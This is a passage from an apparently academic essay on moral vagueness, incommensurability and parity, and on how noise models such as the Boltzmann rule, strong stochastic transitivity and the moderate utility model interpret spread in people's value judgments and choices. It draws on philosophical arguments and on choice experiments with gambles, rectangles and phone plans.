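A single fitted temperature therefore combines perceptual error with shifts in the threshold. For height, we can separate them by measuring the person and announcing the result, which removes the perceptual error and leaves only the shifts. Boerstler and colleagues similarly told participants exactly how many years each patient would gain and had waited, but how people weighed those facts still varied. A defender of the noise model can attribute this variation to people misperceiving the importance of ten additional years of life, while a defender of vagueness can attribute it to people shifting between admissible weights. We cannot measure importance independently as we can height, so we cannot use a survey to hold one source of spread fixed while measuring the other.

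### Schoenfield's argument that moral vagueness lies in the world

So far, the admissible thresholds have been thresholds for applying words. Schoenfield doubts that this fully explains borderline cases in ethics. People worry about whether an act is permissible, but nobody worries about whether a Kidd's Orange Red apple, whose colour is between orange and red, is really red, because only facts about the word "red" could settle that question.

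Her argument concerns robust moral realism, the view that moral truths are necessary and that moral properties belong to the basic structure of the world, however we think or talk about them. She calls vagueness "ontic" if it would remain even for omniscient beings who spoke a perfect language, one with exactly the predicates needed to describe how things fundamentally are. The argument proceeds by elimination:

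1. If moral vagueness is not ontic, it comes from our language or from our ignorance.
2. A robust moral realist cannot trace it to language alone.
3. A robust moral realist cannot trace it to ignorance.
4. So if robust moral realism is true and there is moral vagueness, that vagueness is ontic.

Schoenfield admits that step 1 may not cover every possibility, since some mixture of language and ignorance could be responsible.

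The case for step 2 starts from the supposition that the meaning of "permissible" shifts with usage, as that of "bald" does. Schoenfield imagines a couple, Cheryl and her partner, who agonise over whether an abortion at 150 days is permissible. An anthropologist gives them survey data on how their community uses the word. They find that usage is compatible only with thresholds that permit the abortion, so they conclude that it is permissible and stop worrying. Schoenfield finds it absurd that linguistic data could settle their question this way, although the same procedure would be sensible for "bald".

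The realist could reply that "permissible" keeps its meaning when usage changes slightly. Schoenfield then asks what keeps the meaning fixed. Perhaps one moral property is so fundamental that the word refers to it despite small differences in usage, a mechanism known as reference magnetism. But if the word refers to a single precise property, it isn't vague. If several precise properties are equally fundamental, usage can presumably narrow down which of them the word refers to, and the anthropologist case arises again. If usage could not narrow them down even when everyone agreed about every case, it is hard to see how any language could remove the vagueness, so the vagueness would be ontic.

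The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood offers another mechanism, on which "better" refers to whatever relation makes it correct to prefer an act on judging it better, regardless of how people apply the word. Schoenfield replies that if the amputation series has borderline cases of "better", it must be unsettled which relation makes those preferences correct. A perfect language would need a word for that relation, and that word would also be vague.

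For step 3, Schoenfield considers three explanations of why we can't find the boundaries of vague words. Williamson's version of the margin for error requires meanings that shift with usage, so the problem of the anthropologist returns. Roy Sorensen suggests that we have no connection to a borderline truth because nothing in the world makes it true. But that explanation is meant for contingent truths, which we know through causal contact with things, and realists don't think we learn necessary moral truths that way. The third proposal, which Magidor and Kearns view with some sympathy, is that a vague word refers to one of its candidate meanings arbitrarily, as if by lottery. If we could learn which meaning was picked, that would be as strange a way to settle Cheryl's question as the survey, and if we couldn't even in principle, some moral facts would be unknowable in principle.

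A realist can still say that we simply don't know which amputations are permissible, just as we don't know how many stars there are. Schoenfield accepts that this is consistent, but regards it as denying that there is any moral vagueness. She also offers no positive defence of ontic vagueness. Many philosophers find ontic vagueness hard to accept, and they can instead take her argument as a reason to give up either robust realism or moral vagueness.

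If she is right, the noise model wrongly assumes that A's value minus B's is always a definite number. In a borderline case, there would be no such number in the world for judges to estimate, and a precise rule like the hospital committee's would not create one.

### Replies that locate it in language

Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, accepts that small changes in usage don't affect what "wrong" means, but argues that the word's vagueness can still be linguistic. He uses a theory like Wedgwood's, on which "wrong" refers to whatever property makes it most rational to go from "that act is wrong" to blaming the person who did it. The reference doesn't depend on which acts people call wrong, so a community with laxer standards would still mean the same thing by the word.

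To explain the vagueness, Sud supposes that there are many precise moral properties, wrong₁, wrong₂ and so on, each with a slightly different cut-off. Amputating a bystander's arm to save five people might have the property wrong₁ but lack wrong₂. Sud finds it incredible that blame could be determinately a more rational response to one of these properties than to the other. Either blame is equally rational as a response to both, or it is indeterminate which property makes blame more rational, because "blame" and "rational" are themselves vague. In both cases, it is unsettled which property "wrong" refers to, and a survey of usage could not resolve this.

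Schoenfield's answer to theories of this kind assumes that a perfect language would contain words for the properties that make our practical reasoning correct, and that if it is unsettled which properties those are, the words for them would be vague even in that language. Sud replies that her test for ontic vagueness is too easy to pass. One could stipulate that, of two words "elecuark" and "quarton", one refers to being an electron and the other to being a quark, without saying which is which. Claims in this language are indeterminate even though it mentions only fundamental properties, and that doesn't make the particles vague. The test should therefore consider only languages in which every word has a determinate reference.

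Such a language could have a separate word for each of Sud's precise properties, leaving no vagueness. People might be unable to speak it, just as they couldn't manage a separate word for every possible cut-off for baldness, but that would be a human limitation. Sud also points out that even if people could speak a perfect language, its moral words need not get their meanings from blame the way "wrong" does in English.

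This reply shows that a realist can consistently treat moral vagueness as linguistic. The drawback is that it requires many precise moral properties. Either they are all fundamental or they depend on a smaller number of fundamental ones that nobody has yet discovered, and Sud concedes that neither option may seem particularly attractive. He holds that any realist who locates moral vagueness in language must accept these properties anyway. They would also change what we could measure with a noise model. We could define a judge's errors relative to wrong₁ or wrong₂ and get a definite answer each time, but nothing about the word "wrong" would determine which to use.

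Wen (2024), in *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*, allows the meaning of "permissible" to shift with usage, an option that both Schoenfield and Sud reject. Wen replies to the anthropologist that usage contributes to meaning without fully determining it, much as human activity contributes to global warming without controlling how far temperatures rise. Meanings can drift in ways that nobody intends. For example, "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland and came to refer to the island, apparently through a misunderstanding. Cheryl therefore could not work out what "permissible" refers to from her survey data alone.

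This weakens the story about Cheryl, but part of it remains odd. If usage is one of several factors, someone who knew the others could still use a survey to settle a borderline moral question. Wen acknowledges a tension with robust realism and suggests that realists could adopt a more modest version, on which "it is a fact that genocide is wrong" means no more than "genocide is wrong". Robust realists are unlikely to see this as a defence of their view.

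Wen comes closest to the bridging assumption, because on this account each speaker can draw the line for themselves. A philosopher who supports abortion rights may count an abortion at 150 days as permissible, while an activist who opposes them does not. Whether it is permissible remains indeterminate in their shared language, whatever either decides. But this falls short of sampling, because Wen doesn't suggest that people draw their lines at random or in fixed proportions. The philosopher and the activist presumably each think the other is mistaken. Wen also separates vagueness from moral uncertainty, such as doubt about which ethical theory is correct or when personhood begins, and notes that the two usually occur together. A survey about abortion at 150 days would reflect both, so the spread of answers would overstate how vague "permissible" is.

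If Wen is right that usage helps to fix meaning, it is also problematic to treat verdicts as measurements. Thermometer readings don't alter the temperature they measure, but verdicts may help to create the facts they later seem to report. If nearly everyone in a community came to call a borderline act permissible, and kept doing so, the threshold that forbids it might no longer be admissible.

### Hawthorne's defence of a hidden boundary

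Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, argues that the recent objections to an epistemicist account of moral vagueness fail. In Wen's summary of this account, a moral term's boundary is hidden only from unaided humans, and an omniscient being could find it. This helps answer an objection that Schoenfield takes from Dougherty and others, that moral facts must be able to guide action and so can't be unknowable in principle.

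Wen also credits Hawthorne with identifying the mistake in the anthropologist story, which is to assume that data about usage would reveal both which property "permissible" refers to and which acts have that property. Even if the survey established that people use "permissible" for acts that respect everyone's dignity, Cheryl would still have to work out whether an abortion at 150 days does so, which is a moral question. An epistemicist can therefore hold that meaning depends on usage without accepting that linguistic research alone could settle moral questions.

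How much this helps depends on which property a moral word refers to. If usage picked out something like "takes place before day 152", anyone who identified the property would also know which abortions have it, and the survey would settle the matter after all. Hawthorne's diagnosis therefore works best if moral words refer to properties whose descriptions don't state their boundaries. Finding the boundary would then take moral insight as well as linguistic data, and the spread in people's verdicts could again reflect ignorance of a fact.

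## The view that some options are incommensurable or on a par

On both views so far, patient A has the stronger claim to the kidney, patient B does, or their claims are equal. The views differ over whether anything settles which is true. Other philosophers deny that one of the three has to be true. They think two options can be so different that neither is better and they aren't equally good, even for a judge who knows every fact and uses words precisely. If the patients' claims are like this, people who favour A and people who favour B may be responding equally well to the same facts.

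### Four relations and their names

The definitions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* entry.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | The options are exactly as good as each other, so any improvement to one makes it better | Two patients who are alike in every relevant respect |
| Incommensurability | Neither option is better, and they are not equally good | A successful career in law and one in music |
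| Incomparability | The options are incommensurable, and no other positive relation holds between them | A mathematical proof and a church, compared for impressiveness |
| Parity | The options are incommensurable but still comparable, through a fourth relation | Mozart and Michelangelo, compared for creativity |

If "better", "worse" and "equal" were the only ways two things could compare, all incommensurable options would be incomparable and parity would not exist. Someone might also dispute the examples by arguing that a proof can be more impressive than a church.

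Authors use these words differently. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who gave the career example, treats "incommensurable" and "incomparable" as synonyms. Chang, in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, reserves "incommensurable" for things that no common unit can measure, but which can still be ranked. For example, achieving a lifetime goal does far more for a person's life than a gourmet meal, although no unit of well-being measures how much more. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote of options that are "imprecisely equal". Broome calls options "incommensurate" whenever neither is definitely better and they are not definitely equal. This includes borderline cases, so he can say without contradiction that incommensurability is a form of vagueness.

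### Why some options might be incommensurable

The simplest reason to believe in incommensurability is that we value very different things. A transplant committee might care about how many years of life a patient would gain and how long the patient has waited. If nothing fixes how many years of waiting make up for one year of life, then nothing settles which patient has the stronger claim when one would gain more years and the other has waited longer.

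Dorr and colleagues argued that the logic of words like "better" rules out incommensurable options. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, reply by imagining a society in which people's social standing depends only on their family tree. Ancestors stand higher than their descendants, and two people have equal standing only if they have the same ancestors. Neither of two cousins stands higher than the other, but they aren't equal either, and this isn't because of vagueness. The example shows that a comparative can allow incommensurability, but it doesn't show that "better" does.

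Raz's main evidence is that a small improvement to one career doesn't always make it better than the other. Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, summarise his second argument, which is that some relationships partly consist in refusing to trade them away. Someone who would put a price on time with their spouse doesn't fully have the kind of relationship that marriage is meant to be, so a good spouse has to regard money and companionship as incommensurable. But a good spouse could instead refuse the money because they think companionship is worth more than any sum. And even if making the comparison is wrong, it might still have an answer.

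### Chang's chaining argument

Raz concludes that we cannot compare such options at all. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, agrees that none of the three usual relations holds between them, but argues that they are comparable all the same. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, sets out her argument in steps:

1. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and they are not equally creative.
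2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor, because Mozart is clearly more creative.
3. A chain of possible sculptors leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last in a single respect.
4. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the chain, he is comparable with the next, because such a small difference can't make comparable artists incomparable.
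5. So Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.
6. Since none of the three usual relations holds between them, a fourth one does, and this is parity.

Chang describes parity as a difference in value that has some size but favours neither option, whereas equal options do not differ in value.

Elson objects that the argument looks like a sorites. The fourth step resembles the claim that one more grain never makes a heap, and may be plausible only because "comparable with Mozart" is vague.

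Chang anticipated this worry and argues, against Broome, that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative". Elson points out that even if the two artists are definitely incomparable, it may be vague where in the chain the sculptors stop being comparable with Mozart. The argument would then fail just as the one about the heap does. If there is a sharp cutoff instead, the fourth step is false. Anyone who believes in incomparability must accept one of these possibilities, so the argument gives them no new reason to change their mind. Elson doesn't claim to have shown that parity is impossible, or even that the argument is definitely a sorites. To show that it is a sorites, he would need to know already that the two artists are incomparable.

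Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, explains how a small change to one option could affect whether we can rank it against another. In Boot's example, one career scores 10 out of 10 for salary and 5 for working environment, while a second scores 5 for salary and 10 for environment. If we cut the first career's salary score to 1, it is worse in both respects, so we can rank the two careers without weighing salary against environment. If we then raise that score gradually, each career is ahead in one respect once the score passes 5, and ranking them requires weighing salary against environment. Whether anyone can do that weighing was the original question. Chang replies that her principle applies only where comparing the options already involves a trade-off. Boot answers that if the first career's advantage in salary is only a few cents, we can ignore it,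 so that comparison doesn't show that we can weigh larger differences.

Boot also argues that parity and incomparability have the same consequences for choice. In both cases, neither option's reasons outweigh the other's, and the decision depends on the chooser's will. Chang disagrees. She thinks someone facing such a choice can either commit to one option, which creates a new reason for it, or merely drift into a decision. A judge who had committed to a principle would presumably apply it again, while one who had drifted might not. But either judge could reach a different verdict from a colleague without having missed anything.

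### Broome's collapsing argument

Broome accepts that many comparisons have no definite answer, but thinks this is always because "better" is vague. In *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (1997), he argues that a range of truly incommensurable options could not have vague edges. Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* illustrates the argument with a job in philosophy and a series of banking jobs that differ only in salary. A banking job that pays $10,000 a year is clearly worse than the philosophy job, and one that pays $1 million is clearly better. If the banking jobs in some range between these were truly incommensurable with the philosophy job, then by Broome's argument that range could not have vague edges.

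1. For each banking job in the range, it is false that it is better than the philosophy job, false that it is worse, and false that the two are equally good.
2. The range has no sharp upper edge. So for some salary, say $200,000, it is neither true nor false that the banking job is better.
3. It is false that the philosophy job is better than the $200,000 job, because this is false both within the range and above it.
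4. If it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then it is true that x is better than y. Broome calls this the collapsing principle.
5. So it is true that the $200,000 job is better than the philosophy job, which contradicts the second step.

The range must therefore either have sharp edges or not exist. Broome finds sharp edges implausible and concludes that the range does not exist. On his view, for the jobs in the middle, the claims that the banking job is better and that it is worse are each neither true nor false.

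The argument depends on the collapsing principle. Broome defends it by saying that the slightest asymmetry is enough to make one thing better, just as the slightest tilt of a balance shows which object is heavier. He imagines naming a new suburb of Canberra after the greatest Australian who doesn't yet have one. Suppose there are two candidates, Exe and Wye. The claim that Wye is the greater of the two is false, but the opposite claim, in favour of Exe, is not. Exe should then plainly get the suburb, and Broome infers that Exe must be greater.

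But the example may show only that Exe is the safer choice. We have good reason to take a free lottery ticket, since it might win and can't lose us any money, but that doesn't show that the ticket has won.

There are also direct counterexamples to the collapsing principle, the first of which Carlson gave in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004). Two philosophers, Alf and Beth, are equally able except that Alf has slightly more rhetorical skill, and it is unclear whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher. It is then false that Beth is better, but neither true nor false that Alf is. Broome replied that the example assumes what it needs to show, because the principle rules out this kind of unclarity.

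Elson's counterexample is harder to dismiss. He prefers to holiday in large countries, but doesn't care about differences in size among large countries or among the rest. Suppose that Ireland, France and China are otherwise equally attractive, and that China is large, Ireland is not, and France is borderline. It is false that Ireland is a better destination than France, but not false that France is better than Ireland. The collapsing principle therefore implies that France is better, which requires France to be large. The same reasoning implies that China is better than France, which requires France not to be large, so the principle produces a contradiction from an ordinary borderline case.

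Broome (2022), in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, accepts that this refutes the principle as a general truth, though he thinks it may hold in common cases. He adds that Elson's holidays are not incommensurable, since any country that is neither better nor worse than France is exactly as good. If the principle is not universal, incommensurability and vagueness could both occur. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, gives a formal model in which some options are incommensurable and value comparisons are also vague.

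### Does incommensurability come in degrees?

Broome now relies partly on a different argument. As the banker's salary rises through the middle range, the banking job seems to get steadily closer to being better than the philosophy job. Vagueness explains this, because as the salary rises, the banking job is better on more of the admissible ways of making "better" precise. If the jobs are instead incommensurable, every banking job in the range seems to have the same status, neither better nor worse than the philosophy job.

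Broome thinks incommensurability causes trouble when choices come one after another. In an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a student in occupied France must choose between staying with his mother and leaving for Britain to join the Free French. In Broome's version, the student turns down a fairly safe passage to Britain, then accepts a more dangerous one the next day. He ends up with the dangerous passage when he could have had the safer one. Yet if staying is incommensurable with both passages, neither choice seems wrong.

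If the comparisons are merely vague, at least one of his decisions was a mistake, because on any way of making "better" precise, either the safe passage is better than staying or staying is better than the dangerous passage. But there may be no fact about which decision was the mistake. On the sharp view, at least one was also a mistake, and there is a fact about which. If the options are incommensurable or on a par, neither decision was a mistake.

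The student may not have gone wrong, since Broome allows that it can be rational to change one's preference after thinking again. His point about gradation is more serious, but Hájek and Rabinowicz show that incommensurability can also have degrees.

Hájek and Rabinowicz begin with permissible orderings, the rankings that a person may hold without making a mistake about the options' value. A is better than B if every permissible ordering ranks A above B, and the two are equal if every permissible ordering ranks them equally. If permissible orderings differ in how they rank A and B, the options are incommensurable, and the larger the share that ranks A above B, the closer A is to being better. When that share is close to but below 100%, they call A "almost better".

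For example, they think Einstein and Bach are incommensurable as geniuses. It is easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, who lacked Bach's range, and easier still over Schumann. Einstein is better than Salieri. At each step from Bach to Salieri, fewer permissible orderings rank the composer above Einstein.

Unlike "better", "almost better" can go round in a circle. Suppose there are four options and three permissible orderings, each listed from best to worst:

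| First ordering | Second ordering | Third ordering |
|---|---|---|
| R | Q | P |
| Q | P | S |
| P | S | R |
| S | R | Q |

Two of the three orderings put Q above P, two put R above Q, and two put S above R, yet all three put P above S. With more options, the majorities can be as close to unanimous as we like. In a chain of 101 options, each option after the first can rank above the one before it in 99% of the orderings, even though the first option ranks above the last in all of them.

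The moral cycles that Hanson attributes to error could arise without anyone making a mistake. If equal numbers of people held these three orderings, majority verdicts would form a cycle however often we asked, even though no individual's ranking would be cyclic. The Boltzmann rule can't reproduce this pattern, because it assigns each option one number, and ranking options by number can't produce a cycle.

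Hájek and Rabinowicz designed their account to avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. In the argument for it, we start with a population of people who have excellent lives, then repeatedly make the lives slightly worse and the population much larger. If every step is an improvement, we eventually reach an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living but which is better than the first. Hájek and Rabinowicz reply that some steps are only almost improvements, which we mistake for real ones, so the last population can still be worse than the first.

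Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, regard this as an advance on Parfit's own reply, but think its implications are too implausible. They give another argument for the Repugnant Conclusion that rests on weaker assumptions. To block it without making their degrees redundant, Hájek and Rabinowicz would have to give inequality implausibly great weight. They would then have to accept that a population is not always worse than another of the same size in which everyone is better off than anyone in the first.

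Arrhenius and Stefánsson also ask what we should do when one option is almost better than another. If all permissible orderings but one favour A, it is plausible that we ought to choose A. But then the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion returns as an argument about what we ought to choose, rather than about what is better. The question also matters for graded verdicts. If we ought to choose A, someone who follows the one ordering that doesn't favour A chooses wrongly, even though that ordering is permissible. If either choice is acceptable, it is unclear how the degree should affect anyone's decision.

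### An example with two values

Suppose that two values matter, and that option A scores 8 on the first and 2 on the second, while option B scores 3 and 6. Let w be the weight on the first value, so that the second gets 1 − w, and suppose that any w from 0.3 to 0.7 is permissible. The totals are:

A: 8w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 6w

B: 3w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − 3w

A ranks above B when w is greater than 4/9 (about 0.444). Weights between 4/9 and 0.7 make up 64% of the permissible range, so A and B are incommensurable, with A somewhat closer to being better than to being worse.

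Now raise A's first score from 8 to 8.2. The new A beats the old A on every permissible weight, so it is definitely better. But it beats B only when w is above 0.435, which is 66% of the range. The improved A is still incommensurable with B. Larger changes have larger effects:

| A's score on the first value | Share of permissible weights on which A beats B |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 7 | 50% |
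| 8 | 64% |
| 8.2 | 66% |
| 10 | 84% |
| 12 | 98% |
| 13 | 100% |

A is incommensurable with B at any score between about 4.7 and 12.3, and its standing rises with the score throughout that range. Broome thought incommensurability lacked this gradation. Forrester's complaint about arbitrary edges still applies to the limits of 0.3 and 0.7.

Giving each option a range of values instead of a single number would not fix the noise model. Across the permissible weights, the old A's total runs from 3.8 to 6.2 and the new A's from 3.86 to 6.34. The new A is better on every weight, but this can't be inferred from the ranges, which overlap almost completely. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues on more general grounds that intervals of value cannot represent parity.

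### What the temperature would measure

Suppose that people's verdicts matched these shares, so that 64% favoured A over B. A researcher who gave the two values equal weight would score A at 5 and B at 4.5, and could fit the Boltzmann rule to the verdicts with a temperature of 0.88. If the range of permissible weights were narrower or wider, the temperature would change with it:

| Permissible weights | Share favouring A | Fitted T |
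|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 78% | 0.40 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 64% | 0.88 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 59% | 1.33 |

On this view, the temperature T reflects how widely the permissible weights spread, and none of the verdicts need be mistaken. But no single temperature fits every pair. At T = 0.88, the rule predicts that the new A would get only 53% of verdicts against the old A, even though every permissible weight favours the new A.

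Hájek and Rabinowicz point out that a supervaluationist could use the same figures by replacing the permissible orderings with admissible ways of making "better" precise. The 64% would then be the degree to which it is determinate that A is better. They prefer their own reading because they think people may legitimately choose, within limits, how to weigh different values, but they don't claim to have settled the matter.

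To predict that verdicts would match the shares, we also have to assume, as with admissible thresholds, that people's weights are spread evenly over the permissible range or that each judge draws a new weight at random every time. Hájek and Rabinowicz say that people forced to choose between incommensurable options may choose differently on different occasions and from one another, and they compare a conflicted person to a jury whose members disagree. But we can't infer from this how often each juror's view would win. If everyone used a compromise weight of 0.5, all the verdicts would favour A, and if everyone tossed a coin, A would get 50% of them.

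As in the amputation case, the share depends on how we measure the range. A weight of 0.3 makes one unit of the first value worth 3/7 of a unit of the second, and a weight of 0.7 makes it worth 7/3. If we spread the possibilities evenly over these exchange rates instead of over w, A wins on 80.5% of them. Hájek and Rabinowicz let some orderings count for more than others, using a measure that obeys the mathematical rules of probability but represents how much consideration an ordering deserves. They choose this measure to fit the value judgments they already accept, so we can't use it to predict those judgments independently.

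Finally, whether people are mistaken depends on what they mean by their verdicts. If the patients' claims are incommensurable, someone who gives the kidney to patient A, or prefers to, need not be making a mistake, but someone who asserts that one patient's claim is stronger says something false. Boerstler and colleagues asked who *should* get the kidney. On this view, every answer was wrong if participants took this to mean whose claim is stronger, but none need have been wrong if they took it to mean whom they would select when the reasons leave the matter open.

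## Whether a small improvement breaks the tie

If the two patients' claims to the kidney are exactly equal, a slight improvement to either claim should make it the stronger one. If the claims are incommensurable or on a par, a slight improvement may change nothing. We can test for this difference by slightly improving one of two options between which someone has no preference and seeing whether they now prefer it. Philosophers have used this test to argue for incommensurability, and psychologists and economists have run versions of it on choices between gambles and between shapes.

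### The small-improvement argument

Suppose a judge who knows all the facts thinks that neither patient has the stronger claim. Let A+ be a patient exactly like A, except that A+ would gain ten years and one week from the transplant instead of ten years. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A's claim is not stronger than B's, and B's is not stronger than A's.
2. A+'s claim is stronger than A's.
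3. A+'s claim is not stronger than B's.
4. If A's claim and B's were equal, any claim stronger than A's would also be stronger than B's.
5. So A's claim and B's are not equal (from 2, 3 and 4).
6. So neither claim is stronger, and they are not equal (from 1 and 5).

Raleigh (2023), in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, traces the argument to a 1974 paper by Ronald de Sousa. De Sousa described a woman who has no preference between her virtue and $1,000, and still has none when the offer rises to $1,500, although she prefers $1,500 to $1,000. He concluded that her virtue and the money are incomparable for her.

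The first and third premises rest on intuitions about a hard case. With a noise model, we can ask whether a small improvement breaks the tie in verdict rates.

### What the Boltzmann rule predicts

Suppose that A and B split a judge's verdicts evenly, and that A+ beats A 95% of the time. Under the Boltzmann rule, each rate fixes a value difference relative to T:

(V(A) − V(B)) / T = ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 0

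(V(A+) − V(A)) / T = ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

Adding the two lines gives (V(A+) − V(B)) / T = 2.94, so A+ must also beat B 95% of the time. The even split means that A and B have the same value, so they are interchangeable in every comparison.

A different error curve would not change this. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, explain that a condition called strong stochastic transitivity holds in any model where the chance of choosing x over y depends only on their values, rising with the value of x and falling with the value of y. Under this condition, if x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, then x beats z at a rate no lower than the larger of those two. Since A+ beats A 95% of the time and A ties with B, A+ must beat B at least 95% of the time. Applying the condition again with A and B swapped shows that A+ can't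 beat B more often than it beats A, so the rate is exactly 95%.

In 1958, the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen gave a reason to doubt this. According to *Probabilising the consumer*, he had proposed a probabilistic model in 1936 to allow for consumers' hesitation or ignorance. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, retells his 1958 example. A consumer is equally likely to choose either of two bundles of goods, because comparing them involves many difficult trade-offs. If we add a little to the first bundle, the consumer will always choose the larger version over the original. Strong transitivity then requires the consumer always to choose the larger version over the second bundle too, as if the small addition had resolved all the difficult trade-offs.

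The statistician L. J. Savage gave another version. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first but with a bell, and the child still can't decide between that bicycle and the pony. Asked to choose between the two bicycles, the child immediately takes the one with the bell.

The Boltzmann rule fits this story only if the child values the plain bicycle and the pony almost equally, and probably few children who hesitate between the two do. If the child chooses the bicycle with the bell over the plain one 95% of the time, the bell is worth 2.94 times T. For choices between the plain bicycle and the pony to split somewhere between 45–55 and 55–45, their values can differ by at most 0.2 times T, which is less than 7% of the value of the bell.

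A group's verdicts can fail the test simply because its members disagree. Suppose half the judges firmly favour patient A, half firmly favour patient B, and an extra week of life would change nobody's mind. All of them favour A+ over A, so A+ wins 100% of the verdicts against A but only 50% against B, even though no judge hesitates or makes a random error. Steady disagreements of this kind largely explain the split over the kidney pair. We could therefore learn little from pooled verdicts that failed the test about whether the patients' claims are incommensurable. To find that out, we need judges who are each close to a tie.

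### Gambles and rectangles

People's choices often violate strong stochastic transitivity. Rieskamp and colleagues review three early studies that counted how many sets of three options violated it. The share was 25% for gambles with different variances, 26% for gambles with cigarettes as prizes, and 46% for celebrities participants might like to talk to for an hour. Some of these violations must be due to chance, because rates estimated from a limited number of choices can fail the requirement even if the true rates meet it.

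Chance is a less likely explanation for violations that follow a pattern. Consider three gambles with almost the same average payoff:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 29% | $3.00 |
| B | 5% | $17.50 |
| C | 9% | $9.70 |

People preferred A to B at a rate of 59%, and B to C at 72%. The Boltzmann rule therefore predicts 79% for A over C, and strong transitivity requires at least 72%, but the observed rate was 51%. The experimenters had asked how strongly people preferred one gamble to another, and the reviewers converted the answers into choice rates. Barbara Mellers and Karen Biagini explain the pattern by similarity. The chances of winning B and C are both small, so people concentrate on the prizes, and B looks much better than C. To choose between A and C, they have to weigh a better chance against a larger prize.

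An experiment by Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012), which He and Natenzon describe, is closer to Savage's story. The researchers adjusted a risky lottery and a safer one for each of 21 students until that student was about equally likely to choose either. They then introduced a third lottery that was better than the safer one in one respect and worse in none. Students chose it over the safer lottery 95% of the time, but over the risky one only 78% of the time. Because the researchers had adjusted the original pair for each student, a mixture of cautious and bold students can't explain this gap.

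Although all these choices involve tastes, the results are not enough to show that the options really were incommensurable. An experiment by Amos Tversky and Edward Russo (1969) shows why. They showed prison inmates in Michigan pairs of rectangles and rewarded them for picking the one with the larger area. Some of the rectangles were five times as tall as they were wide, and others were one and a half times as tall as they were wide.

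In one set of three rectangles, two had the same area but different shapes, and inmates picked each as the larger half the time. The third was slightly larger than both and had the same shape as one of them. Inmates correctly picked it 85% of the time against the rectangle of the same shape but only 67% of the time against the other, although the difference in area was the same.

Georgescu-Roegen and Savage described this pattern, in which a small improvement is easy to see against a similar option and hard to see against a dissimilar one. But each rectangle has an exact area, so either one is larger or they are equal, and any inmate who picked the smaller one made a mistake. A failed small-improvement test therefore does not by itself show that two options are incommensurable, or even that the comparison is vague.

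Comparisons with several attributes behave in the same way. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Similarity and Comparison Complexity*, give the example of phone plans for someone who uses 12 gigabytes of data a month:

| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per gigabyte | Total for 12 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $11.00 | $3.35 | $51.20 |
| Second | $32.00 | $1.60 | $51.20 |
| Third | $10.50 | $4.45 | $63.90 |

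The first two plans are each $12.70 cheaper than the third. But this is much easier to see for the first plan, which has nearly the same fee as the third and a lower price for data. For the second, we have to weigh a fee that is $21.50 higher against data charges that are $34.20 lower.

Shubatt and Yang measure the ease of a comparison by dividing the difference in total value by the sum of the differences on each attribute. This ratio is 12.70/13.70, or 0.93, for the first plan against the third, and 12.70/55.70, or 0.23, for the second against the third. They tested the measure on 662 choices between options whose worth the experimenters had fixed, so each choice had a right answer. People chose wrongly about 5% of the time when the ratio was highest and more than 30% of the time when it was lowest. When the ratio was low, they also changed their answers more often on repeated problems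 and felt less sure of them. People can therefore hesitate more and choose less consistently as the options become less alike, even when one option is in fact better.

### A different temperature for each pair

A noise model can accommodate these results by letting the size of the error depend on the pair. The psychologist Henry Halff proposed such a model in 1976, and He and Natenzon call it the moderate utility model:

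P(x over y) = F((V(x) − V(y)) / d(x, y))

F is an increasing curve, such as the logistic curve, that gives 50% when the values are equal. The model adds d(x, y), a distance that measures how different the options are. For the same difference in value, a greater distance brings the choice probability closer to 50%. The Boltzmann rule is the special case where F is logistic and every two options are the same distance apart. In the general model, the distance can vary, so each pair in effect has its own temperature.

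The rectangles show how much the temperature can vary. If we take the difference in area as one unit, the Boltzmann rule gives:

| Shapes | Larger rectangle picked | ln(P / (1 − P)) | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 85% | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| Dissimilar | 67% | 0.71 | 1.41 |

The temperature is about 2.45 times as high for the dissimilar pair, or 2.36 times with Thurstone's normal error curve. *Random Choice and Differentiation* (He and Natenzon, 2023) fitted a related model to 3,744 of the original trials. The model splits the distance between two options into a part that corresponds to the difference in value and a part that only makes the comparison harder. By its estimate, the second part was about five times as large for rectangles of different shapes as for rectangles of the same shape.

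Because d has to behave like a distance, the model can't fit every possible set of data, as it could if d were a free parameter for every pair. In particular, the distance from x to z can't exceed the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z. This limits how noisy the direct comparison of x with z can be, given the noise in the comparisons of x with y and y with z. He and Natenzon prove that a set of pairwise choice rates fits the model if and only if it satisfies a condition called moderate transitivity. Under this condition, if x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, then x must beat z more often than the smaller of those two rates, unless all three rates are the same.

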